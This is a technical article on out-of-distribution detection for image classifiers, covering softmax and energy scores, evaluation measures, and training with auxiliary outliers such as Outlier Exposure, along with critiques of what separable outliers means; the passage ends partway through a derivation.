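# Out-of-distribution detection with auxiliary outliers and with unlabelled mixed data

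## Inputs unlike the training data, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. The model is usually a classifier, which developers train on labelled examples of a fixed list of classes. Once they deploy it, they no longer choose its inputs. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. A sensible system would reject the selfie or pass it to a person instead of labelling it as a dish. A self-driving car with the same ability could warn the driver and hand over control when the road scene is unlike anything in its training data.

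### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

A classifier for $K$ classes turns an input $x$ into $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, which practitioners call logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one for every $x$. No output stands for "none of the above", so when given the selfie, the food classifier divides all the probability among pizza, sushi and soup and reports whichever class gets the most. Ordinary training does not discourage this. It minimises errors on the training distribution and assumes that later inputs will come from the same distribution, as Du (2025) points out in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*.

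One might still hope that an unfamiliar input would spread the probability evenly, so that a low maximum gave it away. Often it doesn't. The exponential in the softmax magnifies small differences: a gap of 5 between two logits makes one class about 148 times as probable as the other. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. (Their paper also gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).)

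*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough number $\alpha$ brings a ReLU network's top probability arbitrarily close to 1. ReLU units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there as $\alpha$ grows. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others then grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the top probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear part within a region, which is almost always true of a normally trained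 network.

The theorem does not directly cover images, as the original paper acknowledges, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image therefore cannot be scaled indefinitely. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra output class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. However, most of the inputs that cause problems for a deployed image classifier are ordinary photographs of objects outside its training classes, which are not far away in this sense.

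### What counts as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the classifier's labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. OOD inputs can arise from two kinds of shift. In semantic shift, inputs belong to classes absent from training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. For a classifier trained on cat and dog photographs, a photograph of an aeroplane is a semantic shift and a pencil sketch of a dog is a covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes, which seems right, since a sketch of an aeroplane differs from the training data in both ways.

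In most of the literature, "OOD" refers to semantic shift, so an OOD input belongs to none of the known classes. Yang and colleagues call detecting covariate shift controversial, because developers usually want the classifier to recognise a sketch of a dog, not reject it. They allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only on inputs exactly like its training data.

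*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) divides the resulting system into a classifier $f$, which predicts one of the $K$ labels, and a detector $g$, which marks each input "in" or "out". The system rejects inputs marked "out" and sends the rest to $f$. $f$ and $g$ may share a neural network.

OOD detection differs from anomaly detection in that the detector works alongside a classifier $f$ and must not reduce its accuracy. An anomaly detector on a factory line looks for defective parts and has no class labels to predict, even if the good parts come in several kinds. Open-set recognition is closer to OOD detection. Yang and colleagues regard it as the same problem with different conventions, one of which discourages the use of any additional training data.

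Rejecting hard but familiar inputs is a different problem again. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog comes from the training distribution, yet a careful system might decline to label it. This is selective classification, and Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, set the two aims side by side. Write $P_{\text{in}}$ for the ID distribution and $P_{\text{out}}$ for the OOD distribution. Both problems limit the share of ID inputs that the system may reject:

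$$P_{\text{in}}(\text{reject}) \le b$$

Within that limit, selective classification minimises the chance of accepting an ID input and labelling it wrongly, while OOD detection minimises $P_{\text{out}}(\text{accept})$. The optimal rule for selective classification rejects $x$ when $1 - \max_y P_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)$ exceeds a threshold, meaning that even the most likely label is doubtful. The optimal rule for OOD detection rejects $x$ when the ratio $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$, which does not depend on the labels, exceeds a threshold.

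The CIFAR-100 classifier that Katz-Samuels and colleagues use as a baseline mislabels about 24% of familiar images. Most users would want a detector to flag these images, but an OOD benchmark counts each flag as an error because the images are familiar.

### The image datasets

To test a detector, researchers take one dataset as ID and other datasets that share no classes with it as OOD. The ID dataset is most often CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, both collections of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of training and test images but divides them among 100 classes, which makes it harder to classify.

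Five collections usually supply the OOD images:

- SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, over 600,000 in all, of which 26,032 form the test set in TensorFlow's catalogue.
- Textures contains close-up photographs of surface patterns.
- Places365 contains photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes in 365 categories.
- LSUN-Crop takes small patches out of the larger scene photographs of the LSUN collection.
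- LSUN-Resize shrinks whole LSUN photographs to the size of a CIFAR image.

The house numbers in SVHN differ from CIFAR photographs in class and in nearly everything else, so a detector can succeed on SVHN using style alone. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* argues that such benchmarks never specify which kind of shift they are meant to capture. The criticism is fair, and it is a reason to check the results on each dataset before trusting an average.

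Hein and colleagues measured how confident an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is on several of these sets. The mean top probability was 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on SVHN and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. A mean of 0.800 is far too high for a classifier of animals and vehicles given images of digits, but it is still lower than 0.949, and a detector can use the difference.

### Two scores from a trained classifier

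A detector usually computes one number for each input and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest candidate, the maximum softmax probability:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

Inputs with a high value pass as ID. The method needs no retraining and no OOD examples, and it remains the standard baseline.

Its weakness is that the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to keep that information by using the energy, which in its simplest form is

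$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Energy is low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, so the detector accepts $x$ when $-E(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Take a classifier with three classes and two inputs, A and B:

| Input | Logits | Sum of exponentials | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 403.429 + 7.389 + 2.718 = 413.536 | 0.976 | −6.02 |
| B | 3, −1, −2 | 20.086 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 20.589 | 0.976 | −3.02 |

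Each logit of B is exactly 3 lower than the matching logit of A. This difference cancels in the softmax, so no threshold on the MSP can separate the two inputs. With $\tau = 5$, the energy detector accepts A and flags B. Liu and colleagues show that, in general, $\log \text{MSP}(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$. For familiar inputs the energy tends to be lower and the largest logit higher, so the two terms partly cancel and the MSP loses some of the signal. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

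Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, and that energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". The second claim is weaker than it sounds, because the usual training loss alone cannot force energy to track density. Adding the same amount to all $K$ logits of an input shifts its energy by that amount but leaves the softmax, and hence the loss, unchanged. The case for the energy score therefore has to rest on how well it works.

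Any score computed from a classifier trained only on ID data has a deeper limit. Narasimhan and colleagues consider a training set that is missing one class, and an input for which all $K$ known classes are equally likely. The classifier gives each known class a probability of $1/K$ whether the chance that the input belongs to the missing class is 1% or 99%, because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one. Using the largest logit instead can also fail, because the best rule for OOD detection depends on $P_{\text{out}}$, and the logit carries no information about it.

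### Counting the errors

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of ID inputs it flags as OOD, and its miss rate is the share of OOD inputs it accepts as ID. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other.

Most OOD papers treat ID as the positive class, a convention that *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) spells out. "Positive" then means that the detector accepted an input as ID, not that it raised an alarm. The "true positive rate" is the share of ID inputs accepted, and the "false positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs accepted, or the miss rate. Some papers reverse this usage. Narasimhan and colleagues use "false positive rate" for ID inputs flagged as OOD, and *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, also describes the field's standard measure that way.

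That standard measure is FPR95. For a score $s$ that is higher on familiar inputs, choose the threshold $\tau$ at which the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs; FPR95 is the miss rate at that threshold:

$$\text{FPR95} = P_{\text{out}}(s(x) > \tau), \quad \text{where } P_{\text{in}}(s(x) > \tau) = 0.95$$

A lower FPR95 is better, and a detector that scores at random gets 95%. Setting the threshold requires only ID data, so an operator can fix the false alarm rate at 5% before deployment, but the miss rate depends on the OOD inputs. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) instead reports the share of OOD inputs detected at a 5% false alarm rate, which equals 100% minus FPR95.

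AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect ranking. It is the same whichever class counts as positive. The drawback, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes, is that a deployed detector uses a single threshold, and any harm from false alarms comes from those it raises at that threshold.

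The two measures can rank detectors differently. With CIFAR-10 as ID and Textures as OOD, Liu and colleagues found that energy had a better FPR95 than the maximum softmax probability (52.79% against 59.28%) but a worse AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%). Over six OOD test sets, changing only the scoring formula from maximum softmax probability to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%.

Neither measure shows what an operator would actually see, because both ignore how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 500 are OOD, and its detector accepts 95% of ID inputs with an FPR95 of 20%:

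| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 ID inputs | 9,025 | 475 false alarms |
| 500 OOD inputs | 100 misses | 400 detections |

The detector flags 875 inputs, of which 400, about 46%, are OOD. If half of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the same detector would make 4,000 detections and raise 250 false alarms, so 94% of its flags would be correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct when OOD is the positive class, therefore depends on the base rate, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended reporting the area under the precision-recall curve alongside AUROC.

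An FPR95 of 20% is also optimistic for a detector trained only on ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID, Katz-Samuels and colleagues report an average FPR95 over the five OOD test sets of 79.94% for the maximum softmax probability and 72.12% for energy. With the energy detector, the operator in the example would still face 475 false alarms and would catch about 139 of the 500 OOD inputs.

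## Training a classifier on auxiliary outliers

The detectors described so far rely on classifiers trained only on familiar inputs. Developers can also collect unfamiliar inputs before deployment, such as photographs scraped from the web, and train the classifier to respond to them differently. These auxiliary outliers need no labels and don't have to match the OOD inputs that the system will receive later, which nobody knows in advance. Developers hope that what the classifier learns from the outliers will also help it detect those later inputs.

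### Outlier Exposure

A classifier has to divide its probability among the $K$ known classes, and for an outlier the least misleading division is an even one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train for exactly that. Their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim P_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

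The first term is the usual classification loss, where $x$ is a familiar input, $y$ its label and $p_y(x)$ the softmax probability of that label. The second term averages over outliers $x'$ from the distribution $P_{\text{aux}}$ of the auxiliary set. The expression in its brackets is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. Its minimum is $\log K$ (1.10 for three classes), reached when every class gets probability $1/K$. An outlier with the logits 6, 2 and 1 (input A in the previous section) would have a loss of 3.02, and training would push its largest logit down and the other two up.

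The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. A larger value makes the predictions on outliers flatter but may also disturb the predictions on familiar inputs, because the same network produces both. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and classification accuracy barely changed. They tuned $\lambda$ on artificial outliers, such as noise, blends of two training images and training images with their patches shuffled, to keep the real OOD test sets unseen. After training, the detector thresholds the maximum softmax probability as before.

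### Energy-regularised training

Outlier Exposure acts only on the softmax probabilities, so inputs A and B of the previous section would incur the same loss. Liu and colleagues train the energy instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{aux}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]\Big)$$

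A familiar input is penalised if its energy is above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and an outlier is penalised if its energy is below the higher margin $m_{\text{out}}$. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. The CIFAR-10 image that had an energy of −11.19 before this training would therefore start with a penalty of $(-11.19+23)^2 \approx 139$, while an outlier at −7.11 would start with $(-5+7.11)^2 \approx 4.5$. The weight $\lambda$, which balances separating the energies against fitting the labels, was 0.1.

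Energy-regularised training constrains the energy, which ordinary training leaves undetermined. In principle, the network can move a familiar input's energy to wherever the margins require without changing its classification, whereas Outlier Exposure has to use the same $K$ probabilities both to classify an input and to indicate whether it is an outlier.

### Where the outliers come from

For their CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs scraped from the web. They removed every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. If this description is literal, other photographs of cats and trucks remained among the outliers, which violates the separability assumption. The resolution of Tiny Images is too low for classifiers of larger images, so for those they used ImageNet-22K, a set of photographs in about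 22,000 classes. They removed its 1,000-class subset, ImageNet-1K, to keep the outliers separate from the test images. For text classifiers, they used sentences from Wikipedia.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because Birhane and Prabhu had pointed out offensive images in it, according to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022). As a replacement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich offer 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of 300,000 pictures, in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their paper. They removed images belonging to CIFAR classes, which goes further than deleting duplicates. They also removed images belonging to Places or LSUN classes and images with divisive metadata. The subset's small size should matter little, because the original experiments often used only about 1% of the full collection and did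 almost as well with 50,000 images.

Excluding the Places and LSUN classes keeps the test fair, since both collections supply OOD test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors under common conditions, requires that training outliers and OOD test images share no categories. The first version of OpenOOD had such an overlap, which Zhang and colleagues concede turned detection into a "trivial supervised classification problem".

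### The original results

Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers normally, then fine-tuned copies with Outlier Exposure, for ten passes through the training data in most of the image experiments. They tested each on OOD sets that it had not met. Their "FPR95" is not the one defined in the previous section: it is the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Averaged over ten runs and all the test sets for each classifier, in percent:

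| ID dataset | False alarm rate, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9 | 9.5 | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7 | 38.5 | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 14.0 | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | 63.5 | 28.2 | 66.5 | 90.6 |

The averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because three of the eight OOD sets for CIFAR-100 consist of random noise or computer-generated blobs. On the five sets of photographs, the mean false alarm rate fell from 70.0% to 53.3%. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, it fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%. For the Places365 classifier, the OOD set most similar to the training data contained photographs of 69 scene categories absent from training. Outlier Exposure made almost no difference on that set (87.3% before, 87.5% after).

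Still, the outliers didn't need to resemble the test inputs. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. The variety of the outliers mattered more. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier came from ten classes of CIFAR-100, the area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%; with 30 classes it rose to 85.1%, and adding more classes barely helped. Artificial outliers worked poorly. When the outliers were training images with added noise, the network learned to recognise the noise and little else. A classifier trained with images from a generative network as outliers had a false alarm rate of 37.3% on CIFAR-10, and further training on real outliers lowered it to 11.8%.

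Hendrycks and colleagues also applied the idea to PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the probability density of images. After training on CIFAR-10, the model assigned higher density to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Training it to assign lower density to outliers than to CIFAR-10 images raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

Liu and colleagues compared energy-regularised training with Outlier Exposure on the same network and the same outliers. Their FPR95 is the miss rate. Averages over six OOD test sets, in percent:

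| Method | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | Classification error | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 33.01 | 5.16 | 73.60 | 24.04 |
| Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 5.32 | 58.10 | 24.30 |
| Energy-regularised training | 3.32 | 4.87 | 47.55 | 24.58 |

Energy-regularised training performs best on both datasets with little loss of accuracy, though each figure comes from a single training run. On CIFAR-100, its miss rate varies widely, from 16.04% on LSUN-Crop to 67.23% on iSUN, another set of scene photographs. A detector based on distances between the network's internal features, without outlier training of the classifier, averaged a miss rate of 54.04% on CIFAR-100, better than Outlier Exposure.

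### One ratio behind several methods

The two losses look quite different, but Bitterwolf and colleagues show that they lead to closely related detectors. Their analysis starts from the simplest way to use outliers, which is to train a network to tell them from familiar inputs. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its output is the probability that $x$ is ID:

$$d(x) = \frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x) + w\,P_{\text{aux}}(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + w\,r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{P_{\text{aux}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

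$w$ is the weight of the outliers relative to familiar inputs in training. For any $w$, $d$ falls as the density ratio $r$ rises, so $d$ and $r$ give the same ranking of inputs from least to most suspicious. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on this ranking, so a detector based on $d$ performs as well as one based on $r$. If the OOD inputs at test time come from $P_{\text{aux}}$, this is the optimal rule from the previous section.

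**Energy-regularised training** recovers $d$. For a given $x$, the two penalties pull the energy towards $m_{\text{in}}$ with strength $d(x)$ and towards $m_{\text{out}}$ with strength $1-d(x)$ (with $w=1$, as the penalties have equal weight). The best compromise is the weighted average

$$E^*(x) = d(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-d(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$$

With the CIFAR-10 margins, the ideal energy falls from −5 for an input that is certainly an outlier to −23 for one that is certainly in-distribution. The class probabilities stay at their ordinary optimum, because the network can adjust the energy without changing them.

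**Outlier Exposure** mixes $d$ with the classifier's confidence. Collecting everything that its loss contains about one input $x$ gives

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[P_{\text{in}}(x)\,P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}P_{\text{aux}}(x)\Big]\log p_k(x)$$

A sum of this form is smallest when each $p_k(x)$ is proportional to its bracket. After dividing by the total, the optimal prediction is

$$p_k^*(x) = d(x)\,P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x) + \frac{1-d(x)}{K}$$

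with $w = \lambda$. This gives $\lambda$ an exact meaning: at 0.5, the classifier learns to behave as if outliers were half as common as familiar inputs. The detection score is the largest $p_k^*(x)$, which is high only if $x$ looks ID and also clearly belongs to one class.

**A background class**, the third option, is an extra classifier output $K+1$ for outliers. One minus the probability of that output equals $d(x)$. The largest probability among the known classes is $d(x)\max_k P_{\text{in}}(k \mid x)$, which again combines the ratio with confidence.

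The choice of score can reverse a decision. Take a ten-class problem, a blurred pet photograph that is probably ID but could be a cat or a dog, and an odd picture that may well be an outlier but, if ID, is surely a truck:

| Input | $d(x)$ | Top class probability if ID | Ideal energy | Outlier Exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred pet | 0.90 | 0.55 | −21.2 | 0.505 |
| Odd truck | 0.60 | 0.95 | −15.8 | 0.610 |

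The energy detector gives the truck a higher outlier score than the pet, while Outlier Exposure ranks them the other way round. The energy detector's ranking is right if the auxiliary outliers are typical of what the system will encounter. Otherwise, $d$ may be misleading, and the classifier's confidence offers some protection against that.

The account also explains why PixelCNN++ did so badly before training on outliers. Ranking inputs by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ alone is equivalent to ranking them by $d$ with uniform noise as the outliers, and learning to distinguish photographs from noise does little to help a model distinguish them from other photographs.

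All these equivalences hold at the optimum, which real networks only approach. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the methods on a common architecture with outliers from OpenImages, a large set of photographs. Most of them trained from scratch on the same schedule, while the energy model was a fine-tuned ordinary classifier. FPR95 in percent:

| Method | Score estimates | CIFAR-10 as ID: mean | OOD set CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 as ID: mean | OOD set CIFAR-10 |
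|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | confidence | 53.01 | 60.43 | 67.57 | 80.55 |
| Energy-regularised | $d$ | 18.59 | 65.60 | 35.91 | 92.76 |
| Background class | $d$ | 18.83 | 72.00 | 31.14 | 93.94 |
| Background class | $d$ and confidence | 16.52 | 55.16 | 33.32 | 84.50 |
| Outlier Exposure | $d$ and confidence | 15.20 | 54.05 | 35.03 | 84.64 |

On average, the outlier methods perform similarly to one another and far better than ordinary training, as the theory predicts. Energy-regularised training does not have the clear lead here that it had in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. It also had lower accuracy, with 73.47% on CIFAR-100 compared with 77.16% for the ordinary classifier and 77.19% for Outlier Exposure.

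### Inputs close to the known classes

Results on some individual OOD sets are much worse than the means. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes but contain similar photographs of objects and animals, so each is a hard test for a classifier trained on the other. With CIFAR-100 as ID, every outlier method in the table missed more CIFAR-10 images than ordinary training did. The two scores that rely on $d$ alone missed close to 95%, the rate expected from guessing. The means look good because the methods missed almost nothing on resized LSUN photographs and two kinds of noise, which are three of the six OOD sets for CIFAR-100.

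The density ratio may explain this. A CIFAR-10 photograph probably looks more like a CIFAR-100 photograph than like a typical OpenImages one, so $r(x)$ is low and the detector accepts it as in-distribution. Scores that include the classifier's confidence are less affected, which fits this explanation.

Zhang and colleagues separate near-OOD from far-OOD tests. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD datasets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while the far-OOD datasets contain digits, textures and scenes. They find that no single method performs best on every dataset. Their benchmark supplies training outliers for CIFAR and for a 200-class subset of ImageNet, but none for ImageNet-1K, the largest task in the suite. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that early attempts by Outlier Exposure's inventors to use it on ImageNet-1K failed with images of 224 by 224 pixels, although the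 method had worked on the 64 by 64 images of Tiny ImageNet. The strongest results for outlier training thus come from small images and distant OOD sets.

### Whether a classifier can answer the question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using classifiers as detectors at all. They argue, much as in the missing-class example of the previous section, that a classifier's confidence in a label presupposes that one of the known labels applies. Training a network to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes either from a dog, and if the dog shares a feature with trucks, the network will classify it as a truck with high confidence.

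They demonstrate this with a network trained on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. Its internal features for cats and dogs overlapped so heavily that a feature-based detector scored an AUROC of 53.7% with dogs as the OOD inputs. Detectors can also make the opposite error and mistake familiar images for OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. Detectors based on this uncertainty could hardly tell these photographs from OOD images, with an AUROC of about 60%.

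Outlier training seems to meet the objection, since the network now sees inputs that belong to no known class. Li and colleagues disagree because Outlier Exposure still leaves the model with only the known classes to choose from. This is too strong as a general claim, since the optimal prediction derived above contains $d(x)$, which is information about whether the input is ID. But they are right when all $K$ classes are equally likely for an ID input. In that case, $p_k^*(x)$ equals $1/K$ for every class whatever the value of $d(x)$, so Outlier Exposure cannot distinguish the input from an outlier. Energy and the background class avoid this failure.

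Their experiment on outlier training raises a more practical worry, that this training can make a classifier less accurate. They trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with Outlier Exposure, using TIN-597, the outlier set that OpenOOD v1.5 provides for CIFAR. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of the OOD sets with new classes, though not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it lowered accuracy on altered images of the known classes (covariate shift) by over 10%. The earlier studies had found almost no loss of accuracy from Outlier Exposure, but they measured accuracy only on unaltered ID images.

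The formula for $p_k^*$ offers a partial explanation. As long as $d(x)$ is well above zero, mixing in a uniform distribution leaves the most probable class unchanged, so ordinary ID images should keep their labels. If an altered photograph of a dog looks enough like an outlier, $d(x)$ approaches zero, the prediction becomes almost flat, and small errors in the network determine which class is most probable. The formula doesn't explain the loss on unaltered images. For an operator who wants the classifier to work with new cameras or in bad weather, the loss under covariate shift could outweigh the gain in detection.

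Li and colleagues consider an added class for "anything else" the most natural fix, but find that it works only when the training outliers resemble the later OOD inputs. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The network then detected bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. They measured the resemblance between classes with a language model's representations, which are a crude measure of visual similarity because "mouse" may be close to "keyboard" in the sense of a computer mouse, while the mice in CIFAR-100 are rodents. Yet a hamster does look more like a porcupine than like a cup, and the result agrees with the near-OOD failures above. Developers would therefore have to choose outliers representative of the inputs the system will receive, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic in many applications, such as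 autonomous driving, where the unfamiliar inputs are different each time.

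## What it means for outliers to be separable

Developers may want outliers that resemble the inputs that arrive later. They may also want the outlier set to contain no familiar inputs, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that existing methods take this for granted by assuming that the auxiliary outliers are "completely separable" from the ID data. The phrase could describe a particular collection of images, a pair of distributions or the capabilities of a network, and whether the criticism is fair depends on which of these it means.

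### The charge against outlier training

Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Outlier Exposure and energy-regularised training each apply one training target to every input in the outlier set.
2. Neither method can exempt a familiar input that happens to be in the set, so both treat the whole set as OOD.
3. Developers therefore have to keep familiar inputs out, which takes a lot of manual collecting and cleaning.
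4. Wild data, the unlabelled inputs that a deployed system receives, mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so they violate this requirement from the start.
5. A method that did not need a clean set could use wild data, which cost almost nothing and often resemble later inputs better than a set collected in advance.

Both losses treat every member of the outlier set as OOD, but this does not by itself mean that they assume no member is ID. One can compute both losses on any outlier set, clean or not, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues train both methods on mixtures as baselines. A clean set ensures that the training target is correct for every outlier. In a contaminated set, the target is wrong for the ID members, and the harm depends on how many there are and on what the network learns from the labelled data about similar inputs.

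### Three properties with one name

An outlier set is **clean** if none of its members belongs to a known class. Because the set is finite, a person could check this image by image.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. Two distributions have **disjoint supports** if no input belongs to the support of both. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, call the collection of all such pairs of ID and OOD distributions the separate space. Nobody can check whether supports are disjoint by looking through a dataset, because the property concerns every input that either source could produce.

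Two distributions are **separable by a model class** if some detector in the class makes no errors on either. The model class contains all the functions a given network architecture can represent as its weights vary. Fang and colleagues also use a version for scores, which requires the class to contain a score with an AUROC of 100%.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a perfect detector exists whenever the ID and OOD distributions have disjoint supports. However, that detector may lie outside the model class. Suppose ID inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, and OOD inputs are between 1.5 and 2.5. Separating them requires two thresholds, so a detector with only one cannot do it.

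None of these properties makes the outliers **representative**, meaning similar to the OOD inputs that arrive later. Four idealised situations show how the properties come apart:

| Situation | Clean outlier set | Disjoint supports | Separable by the model class | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR classifier; the outlier set is nine tenths CIFAR photographs and one tenth house numbers; more house numbers arrive later | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
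| CIFAR classifier; the outliers are random noise; house numbers arrive later | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The number example above, with outliers between 1.5 and 2.5 and a single threshold | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A camera sometimes returns a black frame, whatever is in front of it; developers removed black frames from the outliers | Yes | No | No | Mostly |

Katz-Samuels and colleagues are interested in the mixture of photographs and house numbers. Its ID and OOD inputs are very easy to tell apart, but most of the outlier set is ID. Their criticism is therefore about clean outlier sets. They also write that a detector's loss should optimise "separability" between ID and OOD data. Separability in this sense is a matter of degree and is closer to separability by a model class.

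They count the lack of representativeness and the lack of cleanliness as separate limitations of existing methods. In practice, making the outliers cleaner can make them less representative. For example, a classifier of dog breeds needs photographs of wolves among its outliers more than photographs of bridges, but a developer who removes everything that looks like a dog will probably remove the wolves too.

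### Familiar inputs in the outlier set

In their analysis of the training losses, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an outlier distribution that has positive density over the whole input space, because the probability of being ID, $d(x)$, is undefined for any input that neither distribution can produce, and a detector should have an answer for every input. Such an outlier distribution necessarily overlaps with the ID distribution, so the charge of assuming separable outliers would be wrong if "separable" meant having disjoint supports.

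A clean set matters because of the training target. If the outlier set contains nothing like a familiar input $x$, Outlier Exposure pulls the prediction at $x$ only towards the correct label. Now suppose that a share $\pi$ of the set is OOD and the rest is ID:

$$P_{\text{aux}}(x) = (1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,P_{\text{out}}(x)$$

The loss then pulls the prediction for every familiar input towards the uniform distribution as well. Putting this mixture into the formula for $d(x)$ from the previous section, with $w = \lambda$, gives

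$$d(x) = \frac{P_{\text{in}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda P_{\text{aux}}(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda(1-\pi) + \lambda\pi\,\rho(x)}, \qquad \rho(x) = \frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

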